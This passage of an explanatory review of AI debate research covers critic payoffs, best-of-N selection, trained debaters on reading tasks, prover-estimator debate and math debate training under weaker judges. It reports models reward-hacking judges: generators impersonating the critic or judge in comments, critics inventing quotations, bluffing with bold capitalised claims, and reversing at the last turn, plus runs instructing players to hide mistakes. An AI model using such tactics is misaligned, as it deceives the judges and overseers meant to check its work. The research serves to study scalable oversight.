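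Suppose the score depends only on the judge's verdict, and every gain or loss is one point. A critic that disagrees with the answer gets 1 if the judge rejects it and −1 if the judge accepts it, so if the judge rejects it with probability q, the critic gets 2q − 1 on average. A critic that agrees gets −s on average, where s is the probability that the judge rejects the answer anyway. The table applies these formulas to the two invented judges from the earlier zero-sum game example, one careful and one swayed by loud claims.

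| Answer | Judge | Agree | Name the real flaw | Invent a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | careful | −0.30 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Flawed | swayed by loud claims | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Sound | careful | −0.05 | none to name | −0.80 |
| Sound | swayed by loud claims | −0.05 | none to name | −0.10 |

In the zero-sum game, a false alarm about a sound answer increased the critic's reward whenever it raised the chance of rejection. Under the mixed-sum reward, it does so only if q is greater than (1 − s)/2, which is 0.475 here. Even with the easily swayed judge, the critic now gets a slightly higher reward for agreeing with a sound answer. But when the answer is flawed, that judge still leaves the critic with a higher reward for inventing a flaw than for stating the real one.

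The higher bar also applies to true objections. Suppose the judge would reject a flawed answer 5% of the time if the critic agrees with it, and 40% of the time if the critic names the flaw. Under the zero-sum reward, the critic's expected reward is 0.40 for naming the flaw and 0.05 for agreeing, so it does better by speaking. Under the mixed-sum reward, it expects −0.20 for naming the flaw and −0.05 for agreeing, so it does better by staying silent. A critic trained on the mixed-sum reward would learn to keep quiet about the real flaws that a weak judge finds hard to follow.

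Checking agreed answers against an answer key would fix this. The critic would lose a full point for staying silent about a flaw that made the answer wrong, so it would point the flaw out. But a developer with an answer key could reward the generator directly for correct answers, and debate is meant for tasks that have no key. The scheme might still be useful for training critics on checkable problems, in the hope that they would also point out flaws in problems that can't be checked.

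The generator's incentives are also odd, because it would do best by giving correct answers that look wrong enough for the critic to attack. A correct answer gets a reward of 0.80 if the critic attacks it before the careful judge, but zero or slightly less if the critic agrees with it.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

In the February study, Elasky and Nakasako had debaters write four versions of each speech and keep the highest-scoring one. With this selection, the GPT-5-nano judge's accuracy on one solution per ARC-AGI puzzle rose from 72.6% to 80.1% after debate and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% after consultancy. The solutions were fixed, so selecting speeches could improve the judge's accuracy but not the solutions themselves.

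Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to select the solutions too, and measured generator accuracy. Its critics were fully adversarial, with instructions that forbade them to concede. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both players and Qwen3.6-35B as the judge, and proceeded as follows for each question:

1. The generator writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads each solution with one of its critiques and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The probability of "yes", as a share of the two, is the score.
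3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score it would get if the critic drew m critiques and used the most damaging.
4. They then calculate how likely each solution is to be chosen if the generator draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest average from step 3.
5. Generator accuracy is the probability that the chosen solution is correct according to the answer key.

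The procedure is nested because the critic's selection takes place inside the generator's. The numbers n and m can vary separately, which makes it possible to strengthen one player and leave the other alone. Here is an invented example with two programs and three critiques of each:

| Program | Score without critique | Scores with each critique | Average (m = 1) | Best of two critiques (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
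| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Adding an ordinary critic makes the generator keep the correct program instead of the wrong one. A stronger critic widens the difference between the programs from 0.10 to 0.26, but accuracy stays the same because the choice is already right.

The real results followed much the same pattern. The researchers used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 rarely solved, drawn from competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in the formal language Lean. Selecting solutions on the judge's score alone improved accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1. In programming, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but made the chosen programs correct less often, which is reward hacking. Adding a critic counteracted this in programming and Lean. But selecting the best of ten critiques made no measurable difference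 to accuracy on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal helped in programming and on ARC-AGI-1 but hurt in Lean, where extra thinking by the generator worked better than debate.

According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the critique that most damaged the generator, which imitates an adversarial reward, added little except in programming debates with a rebuttal. Most of the benefit therefore came from simply asking for critiques.

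Selecting stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, because those critiques were better at calculating counterexamples. One program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped tree. Two critiques tested the formula on the same small case, a tree with two arms of length one. The weaker critique miscalculated the true answer as 6, which matched the formula, and left the judge's score at 0.59. The stronger one miscalculated it as 4 and brought the score down to zero. The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first tip and then four on average to reach the other. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails in this case, but the judge did not notice the critique's own miscalculation.

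Arcadia Alignment regards success with best-of-N as necessary, though not sufficient, for reinforcement learning to work. This view has some support, since selection changed the generator's win rate by more than 20 points and produced reward hacking. But "necessary" is too strong for the critic, because selection can only choose among critiques the model already writes, while training can make rare ones common and build on them. The estimates also become noisier as selection gets stronger, because they depend on fewer samples, so a modest benefit from a better critic could easily have gone unnoticed. The critics also had no private reasoning, which would have made counterexamples harder to find.

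Best-of-N selection may also miss harm that training would cause, because the critic can't learn that a certain kind of false trace fools the judge and then reuse it on other questions. On one programming question, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, and stronger selection lowered accuracy. Training a critic on thousands of other programs might teach it to find a working counterexample or to fake one.

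## Training debaters on reading and long-context tasks

Selecting a debater's best argument doesn't change the debater. Researchers have to train models to find out what the models learn from having an opponent, and the early attempts used the hidden-story questions from the experiments with human judges.

### A first attempt with Claude 2

Ansh Radhakrishnan reported one such attempt in a 2023 debate update from Anthropic. A fine-tuned Claude 2 played both debaters, writing one argument for the correct answer to each question and one for a wrong answer, with quotations from the story. A judge model that couldn't read the story chose between them. Earlier debaters at Anthropic had failed to engage with each other over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan left out rebuttals. Each debater wrote a single opening statement without seeing the other's, so it had to predict which objections to answer.

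The reward was the difference between the judge's logits for the two answers. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the judge gave answer A a logit of 2.0 and answer B a logit of 0.5, the argument for A earned 1.5 and the argument for B earned −1.5. The reward doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a debater can gain by exploiting the judge. In the first runs, when the debater argued for a wrong answer, it learned to admit that the other answer might seem right at first, then claim that a closer look favoured its own. The judge favoured arguments with this pattern, even though the pattern didn't depend on the story.

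Radhakrishnan fixed this by training the judge alongside the debater, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested both on 500 others. Later versions of the debater won more debates than earlier ones, but debates between more persuasive versions did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. Accuracy rose with the judge's training instead, from 73.1% at the start to 77.7% after 50 steps. A "blind" judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the other judge had learned something about assessing arguments. It learned this from the correct answers rather than from the debaters' incentive to win. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough for the debaters' skill to make a difference.

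One published transcript illustrates what a debater misses when it can't see its opponent's argument. A character called Dan takes another, Blote, to a building, and the question is whether it is a time machine factory or a prison. The correct answer is the prison. The debater for the factory quoted Blote's mistaken remark that they must have reached the assembly area. The debater for the prison guessed that its opponent would mention a factory, and argued that Dan had only pretended there was one. But it did not explain away Blote's remark, because it didn't know its opponent would rely on it.

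### Debaters that can reply

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael gave each debater a second speech in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters wrote their opening speeches independently, then each read the other's opening and wrote a reply. The judge read all four speeches but not the story, and gave a probability for each answer.

The debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that could take in a whole story. Arnesen and colleagues first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches by Michael and colleagues' human debaters and Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters. In a progress report a few months earlier, *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), Arnesen had explained why such training was needed. Two other open models had behaved like bad school debaters, opening with "Good morning, judge" and running out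 of space before they reached their main arguments. Imitating about a hundred human debates made these models briefer, more combative and better at using evidence.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned on the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. It was also easy to trick. In the progress report, samarnesen described starting and ending a speech with a sentence that restated the question with the debater's wrong answer, which raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. Another trick was to end the speech with a line in the judge's output format that named the debater as the winner. Neither trick worked on the fine-tuned judge. A judge that is harder to fool also makes consultancy a stronger baseline, because an agreeable judge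 does worst when it is given only one side.

### Turning verdicts into training data

Arnesen and colleagues needed pairs of speeches for the same side of the same debate, with a score for each speech. They generated these with branching rollouts, in which one debater, the target, writes two speeches at each turn. Two openings, each followed by two replies, make four complete debates for the judge to score.

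Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.7 and 0.5 in the two debates that begin with opening 1. In the two that begin with opening 2, it is 0.6 and 0.2. Each reply gets the score of its own debate, and each opening gets the average of its two debates, so opening 1 scores 0.6 and opening 2 scores 0.4. An opening that sounds good but leaves the debater open to a strong reply gets a low score, so this method can in principle teach a debater to avoid claims that its opponent can refute.

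The researchers trained the debater on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. Ordinary DPO uses only the information about which response is better, but the variant also uses the size of the difference. It sets a target probability that speech 1 is better than speech 2:

P = σ(7(r₁ − r₂))

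Here r₁ and r₂ are the speeches' scores, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For the two openings, P = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80. If the scores had been 0.60 and 0.58, P would have been about 0.53, and the pair would have had little influence on the model.

The model's own version of this probability is σ(0.5d), where d is the increase in the log-probability of speech 1 since the start of DPO training minus the increase for speech 2. Training brings the two probabilities together, apart from a small extra term that makes better speeches more likely in general. In the example, they match when d = 2.8, meaning the model's odds of writing opening 1 rather than opening 2 have grown about 16-fold.

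The researchers collected 15,024 pairs over two rounds of training, then compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. The debater's estimated win rate against the other checkpoints rose from 31% before DPO to 67% at the end. When each checkpoint debated a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points over the same period (p < 10⁻⁶). Radhakrishnan had looked for this link between debaters' skill and accurate verdicts but had not found it. The researchers did not train the judge on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters' reward did not depend on the correct answers. However, all the evidence comes from 433 questions of one kind.

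Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants in the same way. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before DPO and about 50% afterwards, but its verdicts became no more accurate.

### What the judge gained from each format

A difference between debate and ordinary consultancy can have several causes, since the judge in a debate hears both sides, compares them directly and reads their replies. Arnesen and colleagues separated these with three forms of consultancy:

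- In single consultancy, the judge reads one consultant, who defends the correct answer half the time.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants together, but neither consultant sees the other's speeches.

Averaging can correct for a judge that is too easily persuaded. Suppose the judge gives the correct answer an 80% probability after reading the consultant who argues for it and, separately, a 30% probability after reading the consultant who argues for the wrong answer. Single consultancy counts this as one correct verdict and one mistake. Ensembled consultancy averages the two probabilities, (0.80 + 0.30)/2 = 0.55, and gets the question right.

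The table gives judge accuracy across all checkpoints. The researchers also divided the questions by difficulty. They counted a question as easy if the debater, before DPO training, chose the correct answer when it could pick which side to defend. By this definition, 66% of the questions were easy.

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
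| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points. When the judge read both sides but neither side could answer the other, the advantage over single consultancy was still 7 points, so rebuttal accounts for at most 2 of the 9. The benefit of reading both sides partly explains debate's similar advantage in the experiments with human judges, where a second adviser also brought a second set of quotations.

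Debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points on hard questions and by 0.3 points on easy ones. Rebuttals may have helped on the hard questions, if they helped at all. However, only about 150 questions were hard, and Arnesen and colleagues do not report whether the difference was significant.

### More evidence, but no sign that rebuttals helped

To test the role of rebuttal more directly, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of debaters to give only one speech each. These debaters spoke without seeing the opposing argument, so they could not expose errors in it. The judge was just as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn ones. Earlier studies found similar results with untrained debaters, as did *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where further speeches brought no benefit.

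A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as a one-turn double consultancy, because both consist of two independent speeches. They differ only in what the models learned to do. In the second half of training, every debate checkpoint led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant except against the final consultancy checkpoint. The competition therefore seems to have changed what the models wrote, even when they had no chance to reply.

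The earlier progress report found no such advantage. One-turn debate and double consultancy were about equally accurate (p = 0.38), and accuracy rose with the debaters' skill at almost the same rate in both. The comparison covered 16 debaters, which differed in their base model, the speeches they had imitated and the number of drafts they chose from. Only four had received DPO training, so the comparison was a weaker test of what training adds.

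The speeches suggest how competition could help. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. A consultant can get a high score by repeating a claim confidently, since the judge has nothing to compare it with. A debater that does this faces an opponent whose speech may contain better evidence.

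Debaters also seemed to learn skills less specific to their training judge than consultants did. Arnesen and colleagues showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned. Across checkpoints, the win rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some habits that persuaded mainly the judge they trained against. The debaters' result is encouraging, but the correlation measures whether the judges agreed about which debaters were persuasive, not whether they chose the correct answers. The judges may also share weaknesses because OpenAI built both.

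The judge may have become more accurate because debaters chose better evidence or used fewer misleading tactics, rather than because they quoted more. The second speech gives debaters room for more quotations, and it didn't improve accuracy.

The equal accuracy of one-turn and two-turn debates matters more than the 4-point rise for understanding the gap between detecting and stating flaws. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose the other's errors. Here the debaters became more useful to the judge, but the researchers found little evidence that exposing errors contributed. With only two answers, a quotation that supports one is also evidence against the other, so a debater can help the judge reject a wrong answer without explaining the flaw in the argument for it.

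Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations: the debaters may not have refuted each other in any meaningful way, or the judge may have ignored their refutations. One of their transcripts lends some support to the first explanation. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling through space to colonise planets as missionaries or to make money. Both replies begin by accusing the opponent of misinterpreting a character's words, and both claim that the story never mentions the opponent's proposed motive. The judge can't see the story, so it can check that a quotation is real but not that something is missing. Since both sides can make the same stock accusation, it gives the judge little reason to prefer either.

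A single transcript can't show which explanation is right, and each would call for a different remedy. Stronger models might do better with the same reward if the debaters were at fault. But if the judge was at fault, a debater would gain nothing by stating a real flaw, and more training would teach it to stop. Giving the same judge rebuttals by skilled human debaters would be one way to find out.

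The researchers assigned each debater an answer, so the study could not test whether training makes debaters better at choosing correct ones. Nobody checked whether the flaws the debaters alleged were real, so the study also did not test whether training made their critiques more valid.

### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate for cases where a critic knows an argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) say they were the first to train language models on it with reinforcement learning.

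They used stories and questions from the same collection, but let both models read the story. A debate began with the claim that one answer was correct. The prover divided this claim into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, gave a probability for each, and the prover chose one to divide further. When a subclaim was simple enough, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked it several times and decided by majority vote whether it was true.

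Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model than the debater Arnesen and colleagues used. After every round of debates, the estimator learned from these verdicts by minimising the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one). An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets a score of 0.25. The prover earned rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. It learned only after every fifth round, through group relative policy optimisation, which reinforces the better outputs within a group. Training lasted at most 100 rounds, so the prover had no more than 20 updates.

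Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated but did not steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs had moved from those of the original model, stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 0.5.

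Guan and Hou's measurements give little support to their abstract, which describes these outcomes as degenerate strategies in which the players exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into equilibria that convey no information. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, so it did not learn to exploit anything. An estimator that always answers 0.5 is not part of an equilibrium either if the prover can tell true subclaims from false ones. The prover could then earn reward by picking a subclaim it knows to be true and exposing the estimator's error of 0.5, but it did not learn to do this.

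### The incentive or the training

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, not just a matter of scale. In their view, the theory describes which strategies would be best, but actual training also responds to noisy rewards, the model's existing tendencies and the penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. They say these pressures overwhelmed the intended incentive. Their concern is reasonable and applies to any argument that relies on equilibria, including the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

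But the experiment is weak evidence against the incentive. The estimator was trained by ordinary supervised learning, so a strategic reward did not cause its errors. It probably could not tell whether statements about a long story were true, or could not learn from labels that were often unreliable. Guan and Hou found that rewards were only weakly related to correctness. They also list small models, short debates and the lack of direct training in writing good subclaims among their limitations, and say that the results do not refute prover-estimator debate.

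Model size alone probably doesn't explain the failure either, because Arnesen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to debate better on stories from the same collection. Their debater had an easier task, since it only had to write persuasive speeches and had already imitated thousands of examples, while the prover had to invent a coherent chain of subclaims with no examples to imitate. Their debater also had far more training, since one pass through their data takes about 470 steps at 32 pairs per step, compared with the prover's 20 updates.

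Guan and Hou describe two baselines for comparison under the same conditions, a model that answers the question directly and an ordinary debate in which a challenger attacks one subclaim, but they report no results for either. If models trained with ordinary debate had also failed to learn, the cause would more likely be the models or the training than the use of probabilities. They also didn't test the protocol on deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment can't show whether the protocol protects against obfuscated arguments, which was its purpose.

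Their proposals for future work would make a better test. They suggest first checking that the models supplying the verdicts agree with one another, then training the estimator on well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are reliable. The prover would train against the estimator only after that, with the estimator held fixed at first. If a capable prover still failed to learn, the case against the incentive would be much stronger. Reinforcement learning on debate does not always stall like this: when Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with rewards from a model judge, the debaters' answers became more accurate.

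## Training a generator and a critic on mathematics under a weaker judge

In the reading experiments, researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so training could improve the speeches but not the answers. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the generator work out its own answers to competition mathematics problems and trained it against a critic. They used an answer key to measure whether the answers improved, but not to set the debate rewards. They did not score the critic's objections for truth, so the evidence on whether the objections were true comes from transcripts and the researchers' descriptions of them.

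### One model in both roles

The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote both the solutions and the critiques, with different instructions for each role. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. By itself, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, slightly more than the larger model did at first, but the larger model overtook it after a little training. The researchers chose a smaller judge because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

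The generator's reward was r, its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. A single-player baseline had no critic, so the judge voted on the solution alone. A third version replaced the judge with a program that gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't. This version gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge's votes could achieve.

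Both players could reason in private before writing. The visible critique had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a longer critique lost reward in proportion to the excess.

For each problem, the training program picked one of the two turns at random. On the critic's turn, the model wrote one solution and then several critiques of it, and training reinforced the critiques that reduced the generator's votes the most. On the generator's turn, the model wrote several solutions, and each received one new critique. A solution's reward therefore depended partly on how well the critic happened to argue against it.

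### Where the 45% comes from

Kenton and colleagues compared the highest validation accuracy that each kind of reward produced.

| Reward | Peak generator accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Single-player baseline | 72.6% | 71.7% |

The share of the gap that debate recovered is its lead over the baseline divided by the lead of ground-truth rewards over the baseline:

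(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate training raises accuracy about 2.1 percentage points above the baseline. The baseline had itself improved by about six points from its starting level, so most of the improvement didn't require an opponent.

The 45% is also a loose estimate. The ground-truth figure comes from a single training run. The share would be about 66% if that run's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 23% if debate's peak were at the lower end of its own. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

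After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell as training went on, while debate's levelled off near its maximum. This difference matters more in practice than the peak scores, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training the baseline and so could not reliably obtain its 72.6%. Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator.

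### A judge that approves of everything

Kenton and colleagues treat a decline in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training as the sign of reward hacking. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

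A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical judges, each given 700 correct solutions and 300 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Generator's mean reward | Verdicts right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 650 | 150 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.49 |
| Fooled by the generator | 690 | 270 | 0.96 | 72% | 0.20 |
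| Overwhelmed by the critic | 200 | 20 | 0.22 | 48% | 0.24 |

In the single-player baseline, the judge started roughly at the first row and moved towards the second. Reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily. By 30% of the way through training, the generator was impersonating the judge or the absent critic in comments in about 90% of its solutions, and later it did so in nearly all of them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

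One of the published transcripts comes from this stage. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile during the day, in that order, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator reasoned that any of the first seven letters might be left and that letter 9 always comes first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. It then wrote remarks as if from the critic, saying that the critic could find no flaw, and added that this was an easy win. The judge repeated the generator's argument and accepted it.

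But letter 9 may arrive late rather than first, and an opponent could have said so in one sentence. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can arrive at any of k + 1 points in the sequence, or the secretary may have typed it before lunch. That makes k + 2 possibilities, and summing over all the sets of remaining letters gives 704.

Under debate, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but the impersonations did not appear, and MCC stayed stable for much longer. So the opponent's main effect was to keep the fixed judge's verdicts from getting worse as the solutions became more persuasive. Earlier studies of debate mostly tested for a different benefit, an increase in the judge's accuracy.

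### What the critic learned to write

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Late in training it rarely did, even in runs where it was instructed to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. In other runs, it was instructed to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to call it correct. Kenton and colleagues report that both sets of instructions ended in the same adversarial behaviour. The reward overrode the instructions, as the payoff argument predicts whenever a false objection can win even a few votes.

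The critic settled on two main ways of arguing. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped or claims that the generator had not justified, which persuaded the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, for instance whether it meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles occasionally won some of the eight votes but seldom a majority, though they could still earn the critic some reward because the reward was the share of votes.

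Most late critiques must have attacked correct answers, because the generator was right about three quarters of the time and the critic almost never agreed with it. Some of these critiques probably identified real gaps in the explanation, but none could have identified an error that made the answer wrong. Nobody counted how many described a real flaw of any kind.

The transcripts do include one very good critique. The task is to find the smallest possible value of EF, where E is the sum of three positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, F is the sum of their reciprocals, and E + F = 8. (The original problem uses ratios of x, y and z.) Since F = 8 − E, the product is E(8 − E), which gets smaller as E moves away from 4. The generator treated a, b and c as the roots of a cubic equation and noted that a cubic with three real roots must have a derivative with real roots. This requires E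 to be at least about 3.62, and the generator calculated its answer at that minimum. The critic replied that the cubic has only one real root at this value, so E can't be that small.

The critic's objection is right, and it affects the answer. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97, while the generator's answer is about 15.86. The weaker judge tried several ways to find the minimum itself and failed, but it could still confirm the objection. If E had the generator's value, the three roots would all have to be equal, which would make E equal to 3, a contradiction.

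Another critic bluffed by accusing the generator of contradicting itself about the case where the first term is zero, when the generator had correctly found the two values of x for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The judge worked through that case again and sided with the generator. The critic didn't raise a better quibble, which is that one of the solutions gives the sequence −2, 0, 0, which some definitions would exclude. Kenton and colleagues picked these exchanges to illustrate kinds of behaviour, so we can't tell from them how common either kind was.

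The researchers also pitted generators against critics from different stages of training. The critic's win rate against a fixed generator improved for roughly the first quarter of training, and the generator's win rate against a fixed critic improved for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the critic was still well short of exposing every flaw. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had described, in which honest players forget how to expose lies.

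### Why the critic needed a word limit

The judge tended to favour longer text, and in preliminary runs without a limit on the critique's length, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every exchange. The generator's accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to the blog post by Kenton and colleagues.

If the critic wins all the votes on every solution, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the generator gets no signal to favor correct ones. That would explain a stall in the generator's performance better than a collapse. Since the generator and critic shared one set of weights, training the critic to bluster may also have damaged the generator, though this is a guess.

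The limit restored the balance but did not make the critic honest. The post describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters that called for rejection because of some supposedly catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. With a limit of 150 words, the critic was more aggressive than with lower limits and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers now think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default, unless something restricts the players.

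Part of the critic's advantage comes from writing second. It can tailor its attack to the solution, whereas the generator has to prepare for every possible attack in advance. According to the post, this is partly good, because a solution must be very convincing to survive. Limiting the length of the critique prevents bluster, but it can also prevent the critic from explaining a real error. Some errors take a worked counterexample to expose, and the critic may have found one in its private reasoning but lack the room to set it out. The limit then causes the critic to leave out a flaw it has detected, or to state it too briefly for the judge to follow.

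Another result suggests why bluster is so easy to learn. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generator did worse on new problems under ground-truth rewards, but the tricks that persuaded the judge carried over well. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. They were discussing generators, but this should apply to critics too, because a critic can accuse any solution of a catastrophic flaw but has to work through the particular problem to find that letter 9 might arrive late.

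### A critic that took over the debate

A smaller experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a less balanced outcome. Researchers trained one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as both generator and critic on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The critic spoke only once in one version, while in the other it also responded to the generator's rebuttal and had the last word.

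| | Kenton and colleagues | Concurrent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B itself |
| Room for a critique | 50 to 150 words | up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Generator accuracy | rose, then held | rose |
| Judge's verdicts | stable for much longer than in the baseline | rejected more and more correct answers |

With Llama as the judge, debate raised the generator's accuracy more than the single-player baseline did, but less than ground-truth rewards did. With Qwen as the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could classify the solutions almost perfectly from the start. The evidence for debate's advantage therefore comes from one judge and a single random seed. The researchers had also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

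In the longer debates judged by Llama, the judge's agreement with the answer key dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotive language. In some debates it agreed with the generator in its first message, then condemned the solution in its final message, when the generator could no longer reply. The same pattern developed more slowly with the stronger judge.

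A judge that rejects most solutions can still give the generator a useful training signal, as the hypothetical judges in the MCC table illustrate. The judge that the critic has overwhelmed accepts 29% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones, a difference of 22 points. The judge that the generator has fooled accepts 99% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, a difference of 9 points. The fooled judge's verdicts are right much more often, but it gives the generator a weaker incentive to produce correct answers rather than wrong ones.

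Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in outcome partly to task difficulty. Qwen could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, so its trainers limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues think their own setup is closer to realistic training, since both solving and criticising were still hard for their model. The permitted length of critiques also differed considerably, and the DeepMind critic also dominated when it had no limit. Together, the two experiments suggest that the generator can learn from a critic whose objections are often spurious.

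### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

A judge that can solve most of the problems itself can ignore the debate. To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before it voted and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. They also tried adding a rebuttal, in which the generator replied to the critique before the judge voted.

With the weakened judge, debate with a rebuttal did best on both the stability of the judge's verdicts and the generator's accuracy, followed by ordinary debate and then the single-player baseline. The rebuttal made up for most of the judge's weakness, since generator accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that this rate may matter more for training than the judge's initial quality.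 In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit.

The critic behaved much worse in front of the weakened judge. With no rebuttal to its claims, it relied mainly on bluffs, routinely making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Nearly all its valid objections were about copying mistakes, which even this judge could check by comparing two lines of text. Because the bluffs easily swayed the judge, the critic had little reason to look for deeper errors.

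A rebuttal should help most against invented quotations, because the generator can point out that it never wrote those words. But the generator learned to write disorderly rebuttals, with bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. In one exchange, the critic found nothing wrong with a correct solution and only recommended a careful check of a derivative and the conclusions drawn from it. The generator confirmed the calculation in a few sentences, and the judge accepted the solution.

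The researchers call the improvement in judgement a tentative reason for optimism about longer debates, but admit that neither the critiques nor the rebuttals were what they had hoped for. In the concurrent experiment, a rebuttal didn't prevent the critic from taking over. But that critic could answer the rebuttal, unlike the one at DeepMind, so who speaks last may matter as much as the number of turns.

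### Players with instructions to mislead

Debate is supposed to work even if the model starts out deceptive. As a mild test of this, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and arrive at a wrong answer. In other runs, they also instructed the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones.

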